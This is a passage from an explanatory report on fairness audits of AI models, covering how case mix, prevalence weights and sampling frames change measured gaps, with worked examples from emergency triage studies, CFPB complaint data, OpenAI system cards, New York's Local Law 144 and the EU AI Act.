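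The calibration test has a more basic weakness because the "female and male vignettes" that Young and Matthews compared seem to describe the same patients, with each case appearing once as a woman and once as a man. That would explain why no model had a parity gap above 0.7 points under the blind prompt, which removes the patient's sex. Both versions of a case share one admission record, so a pair that receives the same level twice adds the same outcome to both groups, and only pairs whose two versions receive different levels can create a calibration gap.

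That makes a small gap likely whatever the model does. DeepSeek's gap was 1.3 points. Young and Matthews take its combination of good calibration and a high F/M ratio as evidence that the two properties are distinct. The properties are distinct in principle, but this test is weak evidence that DeepSeek is calibrated for real women and men. A better test would use only the original versions, weighted to match the hospital's mix.

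### Whether pairing makes the mix irrelevant

The argument by Young and Matthews that pairing controls for population differences has four steps:

1. Both versions of a case contain the same clinical facts.
2. A difference in the model's answers must therefore come from the edited details or from noise.
3. Differences between the women and men who visit the hospital therefore cannot distort the comparison.
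4. The average difference across pairs therefore applies to any population.

The argument is sound up to the conclusion about populations. That conclusion needs another assumption, that changing the patient's gender has the same average effect in every kind of case. Let d_h be the average effect in stratum h, measured as the net difference between the two versions. With W_h again as the stratum's share of the population, the overall effect is

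Σ W_h × d_h

If every d_h is the same, the shares W_h don't affect the average. If the d_h vary, the average depends on the shares and so can change from one population to another. Randomized drug trials have the same limitation. A trial estimates a drug's average benefit for the people in it, but if the drug works better in younger patients, the average benefit will be smaller in an older population.

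The triage results contradict the assumption of a constant effect. GPT-4.1-Nano looks nearly neutral overall, with an F/M ratio of 1.11, but its ratio is 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 among those 65 and over. Combined with its flip rates, these ratios imply a net disadvantage of 1.1 points for the male version in the younger group and 2.4 points for the female version in the older one. The average is nearly neutral partly because these opposite effects cancel out, so it would not hold at a hospital with mostly elderly patients.

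Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, with the patient's age set to 25, 38 or 65. The difference between the advice for women and men depended on age. The average difference across these cases would therefore depend on how many patients of each age the auditor included.

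### How two models can swap places

A different mix of cases can also change which of two models appears fairer. The table shows the net disadvantage for women, in percentage points, for two hypothetical models.

| Cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| All other levels | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Audit sample, 25% at level 3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Hospital, 53.6% at level 3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

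Model B looks fairer in the audit, but Model A would be fairer at the hospital. The ranking reverses when level 3 reaches 43% of cases. If both models are evaluated on the same mix of cases, such a reversal is possible only when each model does better in at least one stratum.

In the triage audit, which model is fairer to women may depend on the patients' ages. DeepSeek's net disadvantage for women is 4.4 points overall, compared with 1.7 for Gemini. Among patients 65 and over, it is 3.3 points for DeepSeek and 3.9 for Gemini. The difference in the older group may be due to chance, but an auditor for a geriatric unit could not assume that Gemini is the fairer choice.

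Williams and colleagues provide a clearer example, though it concerns accuracy rather than fairness. They compared how accurately a resident physician and GPT-4-turbo judged whether patients needed antibiotics. On a balanced sample of 200, the physician was right in 71% of cases and the model in 67% to 69.5% under three of the four prompts. On the 1,000 visits with the usual mix of cases, the physician was right in 78% and the model in 83% under each of those three prompts.

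The physician was better at identifying patients who received antibiotics, and the model was better at identifying those who did not. Only 17% of patients in the usual mix received antibiotics, so the model's strength counted for more. At the balanced sample's rates for the model's most cautious prompt, the physician and model would tie if about 40% of patients received antibiotics. The exact percentage is uncertain because the balanced sample is small.

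### Simpson's paradox

Combining the strata can reverse the gap between women and men, even when the gap has the same direction in every stratum. This is *Simpson's paradox*, and it can occur when the two groups have different case mixes. In the next example, chest pain accounts for 10% of women's visits and 30% of men's.

| Cases | Women rated urgent | Men rated urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 70% | 60% |
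| All other complaints | 25% | 20% |
| Hospital's actual mix | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| Sample with half chest pain for each sex | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The model rates women as urgent more often than men for each kind of complaint, but less often overall, because men more often come with the complaint that it more often rates as urgent. An audit that balances complaints within each sex would find a 7.5-point gap in women's favor, while an audit of the hospital's records would find a 2.5-point gap in men's favor.

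Both figures are correct, but the hospital figure measures how many women and men will receive urgent ratings, while the balanced figure measures how the model rates women and men with similar complaints. Weighting the balanced sample by the hospital's overall share of each complaint would give a gap of 6 points in women's favor, because both sexes would still have the same mix of complaints. To recover the hospital figure, the auditor must weight women and men separately.

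Counterfactual pairs prevent this kind of reversal because every case appears once for each sex, so both sexes have the same mix of cases. With GPT-4.1-Nano, the effect itself changes direction between strata, and pairing does not prevent that kind of reversal.

### Why representative data can mislead too

A representative sample gives the right averages for its population, but those averages may be weak evidence of whether the model treats groups differently. Pfohl and colleagues study this problem with an optimal predictor, which gives each person the most accurate risk estimate the data allow. They find that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of the situations they analyze. Groups often differ in how ill they are or how hard their cases are to classify, and collecting more representative data does not remove those differences.

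For example, suppose a model catches 95% of obvious urgent cases and 70% of borderline ones, regardless of sex. If 80% of urgent women and 50% of urgent men are borderline, its true positive rate is 75% for women and 82.5% for men. An auditor with perfectly representative data would find a 7.5-point gap, even though the model performs equally well for women and men with equally difficult cases.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a *controlled evaluation* alongside the ordinary comparison. The auditor chooses a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as difficulty, and reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of that characteristic as the women. The auditor then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the women. In the example, both true positive rates would be 75%, so difficulty explains the gap. If a difference remained,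 the model would perform differently for women even among similar cases.

They weight the whole population to keep the weights within limits. If they weighted only the men, and almost no men resembled some of the women, the few who did would need enormous weights.

They tested the method on California census data with models that predicted either income above $50,000 or enrollment in public health insurance. Differences in personal characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance, so the same kind of gap can have different causes in different tasks.

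The method has a serious limitation when the model is poor. Suppose the developer could have raised the 70% for borderline cases to 90% by training on more of them. Most urgent cases among women are borderline, so the failure to do this harms women more, but controlling for difficulty would make the gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their test cannot separate gaps caused by a badly fitted model from gaps that even an optimal model would have.

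Choosing what to control for also requires a judgment about where the data came from. In triage, controlling for the nurse's urgency level would hide any undertriage of women that the model copied from the nurses.

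## Choosing the population whose prevalence counts

A prevalence weight is a category's share of one particular population. The 8% share for chest pain in the earlier examples comes from one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. A children's hospital would have a different share, and the Boston hospital itself might have a different share on a Saturday night. Each of these is a real-world prevalence of chest pain, so an auditor who weights a sample has to say which place, period and stream of cases the weights describe.

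Complaints about US banks and other financial companies show how much the choice of population matters, because a regulator publishes detailed counts of these complaints every year.

### One database, many relief rates

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, forwards complaints to the company concerned, which normally has 15 days to reply. The company then classifies its own response as a payment, some other relief (such as correcting a record), or only an explanation.

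The CFPB received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 77% were credit-reporting complaints about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three nationwide credit bureaus, which compile people's credit histories and are not banks. The table compares 2025 with 2018 and 2024, using the 2019 and 2025 editions of the report for those two years.

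| Product | Share of complaints, 2018 | Share of complaints, 2025 | Monetary relief, 2018 | Monetary relief, 2024 | Monetary relief, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 38% | 88% | Under 1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Debt collection | 25% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mortgage | 9% | 0.5% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Credit card | 9% | 2% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Checking or savings | 8% | 2% | 21% | 14% | 10% |
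| Prepaid card | 0.8% | 0.2% | 21% | 26% | 14% |
| All complaints | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% | Under 1% |

In 2025, the share of complaints that ended in a payment ranged from 0.02% to 14%, depending on the product. The average for all complaints was about 0.4%, close to the credit-reporting figure because most complaints in the database are about credit reporting. That average would be a poor guide for a bank that handles complaints about cards and current accounts.

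### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used complaints from this database to test whether a model's decision depends on how the customer writes. Priest sampled them from a cleaned pool of 20,000 published complaints in English. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in the sample in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles combine two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest set aside until the hypotheses and analysis were final.

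Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Each of the two GPT models judged its own rewrites. The third system, Jev, judged both sets and returned a probability for each remedy. Priest turned these probabilities into decisions by setting a threshold at which Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model that wrote the rewrites.

Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap between groups in the share awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles for GPT-4o-mini. The same complaint written in two different styles got different monetary decisions much more often than these small gaps imply.

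| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different monetary decisions | Complaints with mixed decisions across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | Set to match the GPT models | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The contrast resembles the one between a net difference and a flip rate. Most of the instability also has little to do with the groups. Style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites explain about 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money between versions of a complaint, while which model wrote the rewrite explains 47%.

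Small gaps would mean little if the systems ignored the text, so Priest also changed the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. The gap between these two edits was 49 to 387 times each system's largest style gap.

Both the group gaps and the instability are averages over Priest's pool of complaints. A complaint that gets the same monetary decision in all 36 styles adds nothing to either figure, so GPT-4o-mini's results come only from the 14.6% of complaints with mixed decisions. Among those, about 26% of pairs disagree and the education gap is about 3.2 points. If such complaints made up 40% of a bank's total and the model treated them the same way, 10% of pairs would disagree and the gap would be 1.3 points, above the 1-point benchmark Priest uses to describe gaps as small. The actual share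 at any given bank is unknown but could well be higher for credit cards, where companies often pay, than for credit reports, where they almost never do.

### A base rate inside the prompt

Priest prompts the model to act as a bank complaint assessor and tells it that 65.6% of complaints require no action, 31.8% a non-monetary remedy and 2.6% a payment. The GPT models nevertheless awarded money at 3.3 and 4.4 times the stated prevalence of 2.6%.

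This does not show that the models were too generous, because Priest has no correct answers to compare them with. The 2.6% comes from the companies' own classifications of their responses, so it does not measure how many customers deserved money. A company that wrongly rejects a valid complaint and explains why adds to the "no action" figure. The classifications can also miss relief that customers received. The CFPB found that when companies chose the wrong category in 2025, they most often chose "closed with explanation" for a complaint that had led to relief.

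The 2.6% also reflects a particular mix of complaints. It lies between the CFPB's overall figures for 2018 and 2024 but is far from the rates for most individual products. A bank that reused the prompt for credit card complaints would tell the model to expect payments in 2.6% of cases, although card companies reported them in 12% of cases in 2025. Priest did not test other base rates, so the study cannot show how much the stated figure influenced the decisions. Priest describes all the results as conditional on a prompt that includes the 2.6% figure.

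### A fact check with its own weights

Priest's check for accidental changes to the facts is a small example of good practice. A rewrite that changed the facts might justify a different decision, so Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare rewrites with the originals. A random sample of 40 complaints would have contained only about six on which GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions were mixed. Priest instead chose 20 complaints with mixed decisions and 20 with unanimous ones, then weighted the results by each group's share of the population of complaints.

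The weights are based on the 14.6% share of mixed complaints. Each unanimous complaint counts as 0.854 / 0.5, or about 1.71 complaints, and each mixed one as 0.146 / 0.5, or about 0.29. By Kish's formula, the 40 complaints have an effective sample size of about 27 for estimating an overall rate, so the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of rewrites (interval 1.1% to 6.6%) and GPT-5.2 in 11.7% (6.2% to 17.8%).

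The two checkers rarely flagged the same rewrites, so the true error rate is uncertain. But changed facts do not seem to explain most of the instability. After Priest removed every rewrite that either checker had flagged or whose dollar amounts differed from the original, 4.7% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs still disagreed, down from 5.0%.

The same approach would work for a bank, but the weights would have to come from the bank's own complaints. The 14.6% figure applies to Priest's pool and to GPT-4o-mini.

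### The published complaints and a bank's own post

The CFPB's database and a bank's own mail contain different sets of complaints. In 2025, 93% of people who complained to the CFPB about a credit card said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. The database therefore contains mainly disputes that the company had not settled to the customer's satisfaction, while the bank's mail also includes those it settled at once. Small banks are largely missing from the database because the CFPB refers complaints about banks with $10 billion or less in assets to other regulators.

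Some complaints that a bank's system would have to handle never appear in the public database. These include duplicates and complaints that the company returns because it suspects fraud, is in litigation over the matter, or believes an unauthorized third party sent them. In 2025, companies returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates and 469,800 for suspected fraud, although one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns.

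The CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015) allowed the regulator to publish a customer's complaint narrative only if the customer opted in, and only after removing personal details. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* reports, from its own count of public queries, that about 22% of complaints have a published narrative. Customers who agree to publication may write differently from those who don't, or complain about different things.

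Priest then removed duplicates, texts in other languages and texts outside a certain length range. The description of the pool does not break it down by financial product. If the pool has the same mix of products as the database, most of the complaints in this test of a "bank complaint assessor" are not about banks.

An auditor could use weighting to correct for differences in product mix, because the CFPB publishes complaint counts by product. There are no similar data on complaints that banks settled themselves, or on how people who withhold consent would have written. The auditor needs the bank's own records to correct for those differences.

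This sampling frame will also stop receiving new cases. On August 14, 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) reported. The CFPB called them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". Auditors can still study the old narratives, which the CFPB is placing in its online reading room, but these will become increasingly out of date.

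### Cases that a filter leaves out

Filters can shrink a medical frame even more. Aljohani and colleagues had records of about 117,600 children's emergency visits for their triage audit. For the main comparison they used 352 (0.3%), selected for substantive clinical information and relatively complete documentation. In a passage about one model's training data, they also describe excluding most level 1 cases, cases that bypassed routine triage and cases that mainly concerned behavioral health.

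These choices suit a study of routine triage, but they limit its results to well-documented visits. A busy department also has to triage children about whom the nurse has written very little. A model might rely more on details such as insurance or housing when it has few clinical facts, in which case the audit would understate the problem, but the audit could also overstate it.

Weighting cannot settle this unless the sample includes some cases of the missing kind. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, changed the urgency level it assigned in 16% of tests when the researchers added a single detail about the patient's background or circumstances. Suppose 70% of a hospital's visits resemble the 352 cases and no one has tested the model on the rest. The rate for the whole hospital could be anywhere from 11% (if the level never changes in the untested visits) to 41% (if it always does). A few dozen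 poorly documented cases would narrow that range more than thousands of additional well-documented ones.

### When every auditor has a different population

Auditors who test the same model on different cases can reach contradictory results even if none of them makes a mistake, as happened with the 20 simulated auditors in the study by Biswas and colleagues. An auditor who sees only one set of cases cannot tell whether a disparity comes from the model or from the mix of cases in that set.

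Biswas and colleagues add up the auditors' raw counts, which gives the same answer as one auditor who had all the cases. Averaging the 20 estimates does not solve the problem, because it gives every auditor equal influence regardless of how many people from each group they tested.

Suppose one auditor tests a model on complaints to a bank, 90 from older people and 10 from younger people, and the model awards money to half of each group. Another auditor tests it on complaints to a credit bureau, 10 from older people and 90 from younger people, and the model awards money to 10% of each group. Neither auditor finds a gap. In the combined data, the model awards money to 46% of older people and 14% of younger people, a gap of 32 points.

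Case mix also differs by age in real complaints. In 2018, credit reporting accounted for 21% of complaints from people aged 62 or over and 37% of those from younger people, according to the CFPB. A regulator responsible for both companies might want to know about the 32-point gap, since it describes who gets money overall, but the relevant gap for the bank is zero.

Adding up the counts therefore gives the right answer for the combined cases, but someone still has to decide whether those cases are the right population. Biswas and colleagues assume that the honest auditors' cases together make up the population the model serves. In practice, the cases would come only from organizations that agreed to take part. If five large banks and no small ones joined, the estimate would describe only large banks.

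### How old the shares can be

Even the right population changes over time. According to the CFPB, credit reporting rose from 38% of complaints in 2018 to 58% in 2020, 85% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. The small increase in the last year reduced the combined share of all other products from about 15% to 12.5%. If a model's bias affected only those other products, the average bias across all complaints would have fallen by almost a fifth that year without any change in the model.

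The average can also fall while the number of people affected grows. Credit card complaints fell from 9% of the total in 2018 to 2% in 2025, but their number rose from 28,700 to 114,100. A model that treated a fixed share of card customers unfairly would have harmed about four times as many of them in 2025 as in 2018, but that harm would have contributed less to the overall average.

Rates within each category can change as well. The proportion of all complaints that ended in a payment fell from 4% in 2018 to about 0.4% in 2025. If the 2025 complaints had been spread across products as they were in 2018, it would have been about 2.3%. So part of the fall came from companies paying less often on complaints about the same product, and the rest from the surge in credit-reporting complaints. An auditor who updated only each product's share of complaints, or only the payment rates within products,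 would miss part of the change.

Some changes in complaint shares come from new rules rather than from customers. By February 2026, people had to click through three extra pages before filing a complaint with the CFPB, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The pages tell them to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau first. If this deters many credit-reporting complaints, the 2025 shares will poorly predict those for 2026, even though they are the latest full-year figures.

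The writing in complaints may be changing too. The CFPB links part of the growth in complaints to language models and AI agents. If more customers have a model write for them, differences in style between groups could shrink. Priest's results give some support for this. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote every complaint in one standard style before deciding, its education gap fell by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. But the same step reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable.

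There is no fixed age at which shares become too old. With two categories, the error in the weighted average is

error = (old share − current share) × difference between the categories' results

If the gap is 3 points larger for card complaints than for all other complaints, an error of 2 points in the share of card complaints shifts the average gap by only 0.06 points, and an error of 20 points shifts it by 0.6. Using old shares therefore makes little difference when the gap is similar across categories, but even last year's shares can mislead when the gap varies widely. The auditor can compare shares from the last two or three years to see how quickly they change, and should report the dates of the shares with the result.

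### Reporting a range of populations

An auditor often does not know exactly which population the model will serve, for instance because the bank has not yet chosen which complaints to give it. The auditor can keep the results for each stratum, weight them to several plausible populations, and report each weighted result.

Suppose an audit finds that complaints written in a college-educated style receive money more often than those in a high-school style, by 0.1 percentage points for credit reporting, 0.2 for debt collection, 3 for cards and accounts, and 1 for all other products. These gaps and the bank's mix in the last row of the table are invented. The other rows use the CFPB's counts.

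| Population | Credit reporting | Debt collection | Cards and accounts | Other | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CFPB complaints, 2025 | 87.5% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.2 points |
| All CFPB complaints, 2018 | 38.3% | 24.7% | 16.6% | 20.4% | 0.8 points |
| CFPB complaints in 2025, without credit reporting and debt collection | 0% | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 2.0 points |
| A bank's own post | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% | 2.5 points |

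The same model passes a 1-point limit on the first two populations and fails it on the others. An auditor who reported only the first row would have used correct and recent shares, but the result would be less than a tenth of the correct figure for the bank.

The auditor can also report the product mix at which the verdict changes. If the other products keep their relative sizes from the 2025 mix, the gap reaches 1 point when cards and accounts make up about 30% of complaints. A bank that knows roughly what share of its own complaints involve cards and accounts can compare that share with the 30% figure without disclosing its records.

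The range is useful only if someone can say where each population might occur. If the auditor allowed every mix, the range would run from the smallest stratum gap to the largest, here 0.1 to 3 points, and the weighting would add nothing to the results for each stratum. Reasonable candidates include the bank's last 12 months of complaints, those same complaints excluding any types that staff will continue to handle, and a forecast that accounts for a planned rule change.

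Each weighted gap also needs its own confidence interval, but testing more complaints would not remove the differences between the rows. Averaging the four gaps would hide those differences and produce a number that applies to none of the populations.

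## Audits drawn from real use and company records

An auditor who starts from records of real use doesn't have to estimate how common each kind of case is, because the records contain cases in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But gaps in the records change those proportions, and most auditors change them further by filtering or matching the records before testing a model.

### Real ChatGPT requests with different names

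OpenAI has tested whether ChatGPT treats its users differently according to their names. It calls this *first-person fairness*, as opposed to third-person fairness, which applies when an institution uses a model to judge someone else, as in triage. For *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), researchers built counterfactual pairs from real requests by generating answers for users with different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the results. The study covered six models, 66 tasks and names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

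To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the private conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers, judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype and reported only the overall patterns. Human raters checked GPT-4o's judgments on a separate set of public chats and agreed with them more than 90% of the time on gender and less often on race. The public chats may differ from the private ones, so these agreement rates may not fully apply to the private chats.

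OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some domains on older models. As at Pinterest, labeling errors matter at such low rates, because wrongly flagging one harmless pair in 1,000 could account for the whole 0.1%.

The overall rate also depends on what people ask for. Requests to write a story produced stereotypes more often than any other prompt tested, so a company that used the same model only to write stories would probably see a higher rate.

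OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, and its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 still has a section on first-person fairness. But its 2025 test of ChatGPT agent replaced ordinary requests with more than 600 prompts chosen because an older model had often given biased answers to them. OpenAI considered these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divided the measured bias by ten to estimate bias in typical use. This estimate is accurate for a new model only if its bias on the difficult prompts is still about ten times its bias on ordinary ones. If training removed the bias on those prompts but on few others, the estimate would fall by much more than the bias users encounter.

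### Difficult test sets and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's recent *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with new models, separate results on difficult cases from estimates for ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both figures for harassment. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of cases on a deliberately difficult set, built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. In traffic resembling ordinary use, it did so in an estimated 0.056% of responses. Both figures count policy violations rather than differences between groups, but a fairness audit could report both kinds of result.

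To estimate the second figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, replaced the last answer with one from GPT-5.5 and had software label the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar procedure for the next model. OpenAI sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, but included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models and excluded conversations with images or audio. The sampling frame is therefore narrower than ChatGPT's traffic, and people who refuse to share their data may use the product differently.

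OpenAI estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, about 85% below its estimate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. It changed its procedure between the two estimates and warns that they are not comparable. When it ran both models through the new procedure, it predicted about the same overall rate of violations for each.

The two kinds of test can also rank models differently, because a model can improve on the hard cases its developer collected and get worse on the requests people usually make. On the difficult set for sexual content, 94.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were acceptable, against 94.4% of GPT-5.5's. In the simulation of ordinary traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of violations was 40% higher, at 0.07% against 0.05%. Neither result is conclusive, because the difference on the difficult set is tiny and the increase in the simulation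 passed only a lenient significance test.

Difficult test sets can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower scores for two earlier models on prompts that try to bypass their safety training, and explains that these prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. A newer model with different weaknesses could score higher on them without being safer overall. The card also warns that error rates on its difficult sets do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 similarly distinguishes online measurements of how common a risk is from offline tests closer to a "worst case".

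Violations in ordinary traffic are too rare for detailed comparisons, at 8.6 per 100,000 responses. An auditor would need about 270,000 responses from each group of users to detect that one group receives twice as many violations as another.

### Hiring tools under New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 makes historical data the usual basis for a bias audit. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

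impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

*Historical data* means data from employers' actual use of the tool. An employer can rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The applicants in the audit may therefore differ greatly from the employer's own applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 38% of women for sales jobs, and 20% of men and 14% of women for engineering jobs. If 90% of the applicants of each sex in the audit wanted sales jobs, women's overall selection rate is 0.94 times men's, but the ratio is 0.70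 for an employer that hires only engineers.

If historical data is too limited for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use *test data* from another source. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and describe how they obtained it. The rules do not require the test data to match the employer's applicants.

The auditor can leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give its number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for leaving it out. The exclusion avoids ratios based on very few people. If a tool selected 9 of 90 applicants, the 95% interval for its selection rate would be about 5% to 18%. But the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people, not their share of the data. A group of 19,000 in an audit of a million applicants could be left out even though its rate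 would be very precise, while a group of 15 in an audit of 500 would have to be included.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor must report how many people fall into unknown categories, and the city's guidance does not allow auditors to infer the missing details, for example from names. This rule prevents errors from wrong inferences, but it means the ratios describe only the applicants who answered. If people who expect discrimination are less likely to answer, the ratios may leave out some of the people the audit is meant to protect.

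Later reviews found few published audits and weak enforcement. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools across the city.

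### Representative data in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. They must also reflect the system's intended setting, including its geography, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who tested a triage system for Athens only on old records from Boston would therefore need to justify that choice.

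The Act does not quantify "sufficiently representative" or require every dataset to match the population. A combination of datasets can meet the standard, so a developer could test a system on a proportional sample and add extra cases from small groups. Article 10 also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. This permission helps only if the sensitive data has been recorded or can be collected.

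Article 10 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postpone it to December 2, 2027, for the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

### What remains of a whole hospital's records

Guerra-Adames and colleagues started with 520,621 adult emergency admissions in Bordeaux and kept 144,888. They removed records with missing information, visits for conditions specific to one sex, and visits before 2016, because the triage scale had changed. They also removed all level 1 patients, the most urgent, because staff often take them straight to a resuscitation area without recording a level. The study therefore gives no result for this group.

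Their American records changed even more because they kept only visits they could link to a hospital stay and a discharge note, which mostly excludes patients who went home from the emergency department. The table compares these records with the visits to the same Boston hospital that were eligible for Young and Matthews's triage audit.

| Level | Visits eligible for the triage audit | Records in the Bordeaux team's study |
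|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| ESI 2 | 33.5% | 48.3% |
| ESI 3 | 53.6% | 39.5% |
| ESI 4 | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| ESI 5 | 0.2% | Removed |

These records differ a good deal from the department's patients, even though nobody balanced them by urgency. Swapping the patient's sex had the largest effect at level 3, which the linked records underrepresent, so the 2.2-point gap in this sample may understate the gap for the whole department.

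The model behind the Bordeaux figures imitates nurses and is not used in hospitals. It imitated them fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.72, within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that published studies report between human experts. But it may exaggerate or weaken the nurses' bias, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues call their result a hypothesis about human triage. They propose that clinicians triage the same notes again without knowing the patient's sex.

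The 2.1% that Young and Matthews cite from this study equals the sum of two of its results. Rewriting men's records as women's made the less urgent level 1.3 percentage points more common on balance, and rewriting women's records as men's made it 0.8 points less common. Both results measure the difference between the female and male versions of a record, but on different patients, so the correct summary is their weighted average, 1.1 points.

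Hospital records can also contain details that an auditor would struggle to invent, such as the sex of the triage nurse in the Bordeaux records. In cases triaged by female nurses, the model was more likely to give the less urgent level to the female version, but in cases triaged by male nurses the gap was close to zero. Male nurses triaged far fewer cases, and the study cannot explain why the gap differed, but the hospital can investigate this specific pattern.

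### Nearly 40,000 Greek patients and no comparison by sex

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 emergency cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki. Every visit between June 2024 and July 2025 was eligible, so the sample should closely match the hospital's patients in that period. It is many times larger than the samples in most earlier studies of this kind.

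The study nevertheless shows little about fairness. The hospital did not record ethnicity, so reweighting could not produce a comparison between ethnic groups. It did record sex, but the researchers planned subgroup results only by clinic and by whether the patient was admitted. They gave the models the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, but not sex. They could still have compared accuracy for women and men, which might differ if the models did worse on symptoms that are more common in one sex.

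Large samples can also hide poor results in small categories. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right clinic for 67.1% of patients. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for eye problems but only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the most critical patients.

The models were not all scored on the same patients, because Nedos and colleagues excluded unusable answers, such as ones naming a clinic that does not exist. This removed 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 9.6% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek matched the doctors' urgency level in 61.7% of the remaining cases. If each unusable answer counted as an error, the figure would be about 56%. For their closest comparison, the researchers used only patients for whom all three leading models had given valid answers. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out patients for whom any of the three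 gave an unusable answer.

Past decisions also shape what the records contain. Most patients with missing vital signs had clearly minor problems. A model could therefore use a missing blood pressure as a sign that the doctor did not consider the case urgent. In live use, the model might have to answer before anyone had made that judgment, so it could be less accurate than it was on the records.

### How matching changes a set of mortgage applications

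Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used real mortgage applications to test whether models treat applicants differently according to the racial makeup of their neighborhood. US lenders must report applications to the government, and the public records include the reasons for each denial. The researchers built their sample in several steps:

1. They started with 185,957 applications from five states.
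2. They selected 42,436 applications for ordinary home-purchase loans that lenders had denied after automated underwriting, with at least one reason recorded.
3. From these they took applications in neighborhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population.
4. They looked for a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. If none was within 10%, they dropped the application.
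5. They wrote a second version of each remaining application with the White neighborhood's income and minority share, leaving the applicant's finances unchanged.

The audit used 8,373 pairs of applications, each matching an original from a minority neighborhood with a White-neighborhood version. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood application significantly more often in most of the groups tested. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the White-neighborhood versions.

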